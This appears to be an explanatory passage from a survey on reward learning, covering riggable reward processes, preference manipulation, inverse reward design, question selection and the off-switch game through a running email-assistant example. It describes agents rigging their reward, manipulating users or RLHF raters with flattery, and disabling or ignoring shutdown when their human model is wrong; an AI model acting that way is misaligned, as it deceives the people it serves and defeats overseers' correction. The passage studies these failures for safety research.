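Even honest people can give different answers depending on what the agent asks and whom it asks. If the agent is trying to score well on the objective while learning it, it may prefer the answers that are easiest to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the first answer as final. The child earns a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if the answer is "banker", but only 1 for becoming a doctor if the answer is "doctor".

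If a child doesn't know what their parents will answer, but both would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable*, because the world alone determines the objective and the agent's actions only reveal it.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the objective by choosing whom to ask. The process is then *riggable*, meaning the agent's actions can shift what it expects to learn. The child will ask the mother even if doing so lowers its score by 1 point under both reward functions, since 10 − 1 is more than 1.

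In a case between these two, the agent can't shift the odds but can still affect the result. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, white and black are equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will choose to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

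Armstrong and colleagues ran the career example on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and the father closer than the mother. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent gave each career a 50% chance of being right. They compared the standard agent with one whose objective was whatever the mother would say if asked. They scored both agents using her answer.

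| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear what it already knows | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each "banker" or "doctor", independently | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

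In the second row, the standard agent can predict the answer perfectly but doesn't count it as known until someone says it. Staying ignorant lets the agent credit itself with half of the banker's reward.

The other agent avoids these problems because its objective is what the mother *would* say under a fixed plan, and the agent's real actions can't change that answer. Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process in this way. They compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the person would have written.

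The conversion requires designers to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to be able to correct the agent later may therefore have to accept some risk of manipulation.

An agent that treats the person's objective as a fixed fact and updates on signals by Bayes' rule is uninfluenceable as long as it uses the same human model for planning and learning. If the models differ, it can lose this property. For example, the agent might predict when planning that almost anyone will answer "yes" to a leading question, but treat every "yes" as sincere when learning. It can then ask leading questions until it has "learned" an objective that is easy to satisfy.

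### When the agent changes what the person wants

Bayes' rule doesn't help if the person has no fixed objective to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single θ with one that can change at every step, partly in response to the agent. This θ covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and emotions. The agent may then interpret every signal correctly and still not know what to do, because the same person judges the same events differently at different times.

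In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He is opposed to this at first, and the first exposure is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom each further exposure is worth 100. Leaving him alone is worth 0. A system that adds up his reactions as they happen gets −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective.

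Judging everything by Bob's initial wants would protect him here, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. It can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step scores −10 by his new standards.

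Planning over a shorter period removes the means or the incentive to influence people slowly, but it encourages other forms of influence. Clickbait gets a good reaction now but reduces the user's trust later, so a system will choose it if it plans only one step ahead, but not if it plans further.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Whose verdict counts | Main weakness |
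|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in wants they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on helping them improve on that path, and can still influence them |
| The person at each moment, but the agent may not affect how their wants develop | May allow little except inaction |
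| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the agent less capable |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version they could become, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | May allow nothing except inaction |

They compare standard RLHF for language models to the second row, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. This gives a model an incentive to sway raters with flattery or an authoritative tone, in addition to the incentives that raters' false beliefs already create.

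The last row is attractive because nobody needs to decide which influence is legitimate. If every version of a person would welcome the change, the agent can go ahead. But the original Bob objects to any exposure, so the agent may do nothing.

We can't tell from the numbers alone which version of Bob should count. If the same numbers described someone who dreads physiotherapy and is later glad of it, the influence would seem welcome. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may sometimes be impossible to identify from the formal structure of the problem. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result, except that the missing premise is about which of a person's wants should count, not which of their actions are mistakes. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it.

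Three of the eight objectives also require the agent to know what would have happened if it had done nothing. This may be easy to estimate for a thermostat. But if someone has used an assistant every day for years, it had already influenced them before they gave any of their recent signals. Evidence about how their wants would otherwise have developed has to come from other sources, such as people who never used the assistant.

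## Acting, asking and deferring when the reading may be wrong

An agent often has to act before anyone knows how a person chooses their signals. It can pick actions that do little harm if its reading is wrong, look for signs that none of its hypotheses is right, ask a question, or give the person a chance to stop it.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to send a contract to Sam, but she knows two Sams, a lawyer and a client. The assistant is 80% sure she means the lawyer. For her, sending the contract to the right Sam is worth 10, sending it to the wrong one is worth −50, and being interrupted by a question is worth −1.

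sending to the lawyer: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2

asking first: 10 − 1 = 9

The assistant should ask. At a confidence of p, sending is worth 60p − 50, which exceeds 9 only if p is above 98.3%.

Now suppose the user always clicks the top name in a list out of habit. This week she clicked the lawyer's name three times in a list of the two Sams, where it was at the top. The clicks contain no information about which Sam she means, so the probability that she means the lawyer is still 80%, and sending the contract is still worth −2. But the assistant's human model assumes that each click is a deliberate choice, 2.9 times as likely if she means the lawyer. The assistant therefore raises the odds from 4 to 1 to about 98 to 1, which makes it 99% sure. It calculates that sending is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4 and sends the contract without asking.

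### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies caution to reward functions that engineers write by hand. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function gives it no penalty, and a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive through lava.

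Their robot treats the written function as evidence of the one Alice intended. It assumes that she tested her function in a training environment and probably chose one that worked well there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

If the training map had no lava, Alice's function would have produced the same behaviour there whether she hated lava or loved it. The function therefore leaves the robot as unsure about lava as it was before. The robot does learn that she prefers dirt to grass, because that preference affected the training routes.

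To turn the formula into probabilities, the robot has to compare Alice's function with every other function she might have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. The researchers approximate this in two ways. The first compares her function with a random sample of alternatives. The second works out the behaviour her function produces in training, then runs ordinary IRL as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

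Ramachandran and Amir showed that a robot maximising expected reward acts as if the average of its candidate reward functions were the true one, so uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make the robot cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample candidates from its belief and choose the path with the best worst-case reward across the sample.

The experiments used simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In some tests the robot had a feature that identified lava. In harder ones it had only 50 raw measurements of each square and had not been told that lava existed. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in both kinds of test. Both robots did worse when Alice's function relied on a classifier that forced every square into one of the three familiar types. The literal robot did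 worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to use the raw measurements to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels.

The same planner could help the assistant if the user is on a flight and can't answer. Suppose the assistant can leave a draft for her to address, which is worth 2 whichever Sam she meant. Sending could be worth as little as −50, so the assistant leaves the draft, though two details can change that choice.

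- **The sample.** If the assistant draws 20 candidates at 80% confidence, there is only a 1% chance that they all say "the lawyer". At 99% confidence the chance is 82%, and the planner then sees no risk in sending.
- **The zero point.** If the designer measures every outcome relative to sending the contract to the lawyer, sending scores 0 under both readings. The draft scores −8 if she meant the lawyer and 52 if she meant the client. The worst case for the draft is now lower, so the "cautious" assistant sends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the choice of reference point made a substantial difference in their tests too.

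Their robot also avoids anything unfamiliar that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. And it needs to know where Alice tested her function. If it wrongly believes that her training map contained lava, it will interpret the missing penalty as a sign that lava is harmless. The researchers acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and leaves out systematic biases. They expect that using the robot's uncertainty well will depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

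### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

Caution doesn't help if the true objective is missing from the agent's list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the robot estimate β, the person's apparent reliability, together with the objective. If the person looks unreliable under every objective on the list, this is a warning that the list may be missing something they care about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes this approach as reasoning about how well the robot's hypotheses explain a person's input and flagging what they can't explain.

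Suppose the assistant sees that six of the user's last ten contracts went to the lawyer and four to the client. It considers only two hypotheses, that she prefers the lawyer by 1 point or that she prefers the client by 1 point. With β fixed at 5, her choices favour the lawyer hypothesis by exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1, and the assistant predicts with 99% confidence that the next contract will go to the lawyer. If it estimates β instead, the best value is ln(6/4), or about 0.4. The odds are then only about 2 to 1, so the assistant has a reason to ask.

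The user sends drafts to the lawyer and signed copies to the client. β was low because the assistant had left out whether a contract is signed. Once it includes that feature, all ten choices make sense.

A low β can mean that the model is wrong or that the person is careless, and β alone isn't enough to tell which. The test can also miss a wrong model. The three clicks on the lawyer's name look like the choices of a very reliable person. The robot that treated an option the person couldn't see as one they kept rejecting would get no warning either, because its model fitted the choices perfectly.

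### Choosing a question

Many query methods pick the question with the highest expected *information gain*, the average amount by which the answer will reduce uncertainty about the objective:

information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. At 80% confidence, the assistant has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about which Sam the user means, and a perfectly reliable answer would remove all of it. At 99%, it has only 0.08 bits. A false model of her clicks that raises the assistant's confidence from 80% to 99% makes the question look about one-ninth as informative as it is.

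The agent also needs a model of how people answer. Suppose the user is in a hurry and names the wrong Sam one time in ten. An assistant that knows this sends the contract if she says "the lawyer", since that answer makes it 97% sure. If she says "the client", it is only 69% sure and holds the contract back. On average, asking is worth 5.2. An assistant that trusts every answer completely gets only

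0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 3

### Asking about what the teaching left out

Someone demonstrating a task may neglect something they care about because they can't attend to everything at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes at varying distances from a laptop. The person may not care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

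In their model, each feature i of a path has its own attention level β_i, and the probability of the path is proportional to

exp(sum over features of β_i × θ_i × the path's score on feature i)

Behaviour depends only on the product of β_i and θ_i, as with Lerner's state-dependent β. The robot therefore can't distinguish indifference (θ_i = 0) from inattention (β_i = 0) by watching, so it asks.

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature the person was controlling should vary little.
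2. It compares this variation with simulations in which a demonstrator did or did not control the feature. A language model screens out features that are probably irrelevant to the task.
3. It names the neglected feature, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and requests more demonstrations.
4. It combines the old and new demonstrations, giving each set more weight on the features the person was presumably attending to.

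Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers scored the learned reward functions on a scale where 1 is the full range between the best and worst test paths. New demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but lowered it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour. The difference was statistically significant but small. Participants had learned in advance that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. The study therefore tested whether explanations direct attention, but did not test whether the robot can detect indifference.

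*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons between two paths. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Almost all of its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the information-gain rule picks pairs of paths that differ in them. In simulations, this improved the score by an average of 13% after five questions compared with standard active learning, and by 30.8% in the best case.

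In a second study with 12 people, the new starting belief and an explanation of what to focus on each significantly improved the reward functions, and using both helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But participants didn't significantly prefer them, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves.

That participant's habit could mislead the robot, which assumes that people told to focus on one feature ignore the others. Suppose the robot asks about distance from a person, and the path that stays further away also spills the coffee. If someone rejects that path because of the spill, the robot would infer that they want it closer to people. In the simulations, explanations helped early on, but with only one neglected feature the score later declined, because the robot can't learn from answers about a single feature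 how to weigh it against the others.

### Choosing where to learn

Some things a person wants never show in a single environment, as with the person who lived far from any lake. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend the earlier results on learning from several environments to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They prove that even unlimited feedback of all four types in one environment can fail to rule out objectives that feedback from another environment would.

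Their algorithm helps a teacher choose environments that together can rule out as many wrong objectives as possible, and then choose feedback within them. On simulated grids, the resulting reward functions led to zero or near-zero regret in layouts the agent had never seen, while the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen environments led to more. Demonstrations narrowed the possible objectives most when there were five examples of each type of feedback, but comparisons did when examples were unlimited.

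The teacher in this method knows the true reward function and never makes a mistake. The agent discards every objective that conflicts with any piece of feedback, so one wrong answer could permanently eliminate the right objective.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment. It first tries each environment in turn, then requests demonstrations where they would add the most information. In a test with 100 mazes, a learner that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100. The first learner often picked mazes with no route to any goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all worth the same to them.

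The main results assume that the agent knows the expert's β. Villin and colleagues also give a bound for experts who deviate slightly from the model. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the regret after n demonstrations is at most on the order of

C/n + ε

where C depends on the task and ε is how far the expert's own behaviour falls short of what the model calls optimal. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the second never does. If the only error is a wrong β, the bound on ε grows with the square of the relative error, so being wrong by 20% can cost four times as much as being wrong by 10%.

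This result is milder than the misspecification theorems discussed earlier because it covers a milder kind of error. It requires the expert to behave in every environment as the model predicts for a single objective close to the true one. The user who always clicks the top name doesn't satisfy this condition, because she appears to want a different Sam when the list changes order.

All four methods assume that the agent knows how people respond, at least approximately.

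| Method | What it chooses | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted explanations (Merker and colleagues) | The feature to demonstrate | Boltzmann choice, with attention levels that the designer sets |
| Targeted comparisons (Merker and colleagues) | The two paths to compare | Bradley–Terry choice, with no attention to other features after an explanation |
| Teaching across environments (Larian and colleagues) | Environments and feedback | A teacher who knows the reward function and never errs |
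| Active IRL (Villin and colleagues) | The environment for the next demonstration | Maximum causal entropy with a known β, or behaviour close to it |

### Letting the person stop the agent

The assistant could also announce that it will send the contract to the lawyer in one minute unless the user cancels. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses this kind of choice. A robot can act at once, bypassing human oversight, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Switching off is worth 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets out a version in which the person knows what the action is worth, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its value.

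If the person never makes a mistake, waiting turns every bad outcome into 0 and leaves good outcomes unchanged. At 80% confidence, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to the assistant, compared with −2 for sending at once. The robot leaves the off switch working because the person's decision contains information it lacks, even though its objective includes no separate reward for obedience.

The calculation changes if the user sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the user decides wrongly one time in ten, either cancelling a correct message or letting a wrong one through.

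| | Assistant is 80% sure | Assistant is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Sends at once | −2 | 9.4 |
| Waits, and the user never errs | 8 | 9.9 |
| Waits, and the user errs one time in ten | 6.2 | 8.9 |

At 80% confidence, the assistant does best to wait if the user is wrong less than about 44% of the time, and to switch itself off if she is wrong more often. At 99% confidence, it would wait only if she was wrong less than about 5% of the time. So if the extra confidence came from misreading her clicks, the assistant bypasses her when it most needs her to intervene.

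*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person first sends a signal about their preferences and the robot estimates their utilities from it. The paper proves that the robot never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty alone may not be enough.

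### When disobedience is a mistake

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) defend some disobedience. They show that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders.

For example, suppose good evidence makes the assistant 95% sure that a contract should go to the client, but the user tells it to send the contract to the lawyer. If she names the right Sam nine times in ten, the assistant should still be 68% sure that she wants the client to have it. Obeying would be worth about −31, so the assistant does better to hold the contract back or ask. But if the 95% came from a faulty model and the odds were really even, her order would be right nine times in ten. Obeying would then be worth 4, and holding back would forgo that gain.

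Milli and colleagues study how a robot's performance suffers when it is wrong about which features a person cares about or how rational the person is. They suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a more fundamental objection. An agent that learns values has a reason to follow a shutdown command only if the command gives it information about which actions are valuable. Carey constructs scenarios in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes that reason. If the assistant's programmer forgot about confidentiality, every reward function in the set might assign 5 or more to sending the contract to either Sam and 0 to stopping. When the user cancels, the assistant can then only conclude that she has made a mistake, however uncertain it is about which function is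 correct.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the dispute as a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues are right when the agent has a good model and Carey when it has a bad one, but the agent would justify disobedience with the same calculation in both cases.

One reply is to look for errors in the model before the agent relies on it, and Milli and colleagues study how robots can start to do this. Another is to state exactly when deference is safe. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game (CIRL) shuts down when it should under four conditions:

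- Its observations settle the hidden variable on which the person's judgement may depend.
- It is able to shut down.
- The person never requests a shutdown that isn't needed.
- It knows what the person has observed.

These conditions are hard to meet. The third fails if the user sometimes cancels by mistake, and the fourth fails if the assistant doesn't know what she has read.

Carey prefers guarantees that depend on less, such as one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on an entire prior or set of reward functions being correct. A cancel button that stops the program whatever the assistant believes would fit this preference, though Carey also describes difficulties with simple attempts. A related approach changes the agent's reward to make the agent indifferent to being shut down. It then has no incentive to resist the button even if it misreads the person, but indifference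 doesn't give it a reason to ask her anything.

### Uncertainty about the human model

The assistant that misread the clicks was uncertain about the objective, but it had no doubt about how the user clicks. Suppose it also considers that she may always click the top name. The clicks then contain no information, so under this second model it is 80% sure of the lawyer. If it gives the second model a probability of q, its overall confidence is

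(1 − q) × 0.99 + q × 0.80

Once q exceeds about 3.5%, this falls below the 98.3% needed to send without asking. A small doubt about the human model is enough to make asking the better choice, because a wrong message is so much worse than a question.

The assistant can start with even less doubt and still have reason to ask. Three clicks on the lawyer were certain if the user always clicks the top name, but had a probability of only about one third under the deliberate-choice model. They therefore triple the odds of the habit, and an initial probability of 1.2% for the habit is enough to make the assistant ask. Losey and O'Malley's robot applied the same kind of joint update to teaching strategies.

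The protection works only if the assistant includes the habit among the models it considers. If it assigns the habit zero probability, its confidence in the lawyer will keep rising with each click.

How the assistant asks also affects what it can learn from the answer. If it shows the same list and asks the user to pick a Sam, she may click the top name again out of habit. The assistant should move the client above the lawyer before asking. If she still picks the lawyer, that habit can't explain her answer. If she picks the client, she may have meant the client or just clicked the top name, so the assistant should ask her to type the surname.
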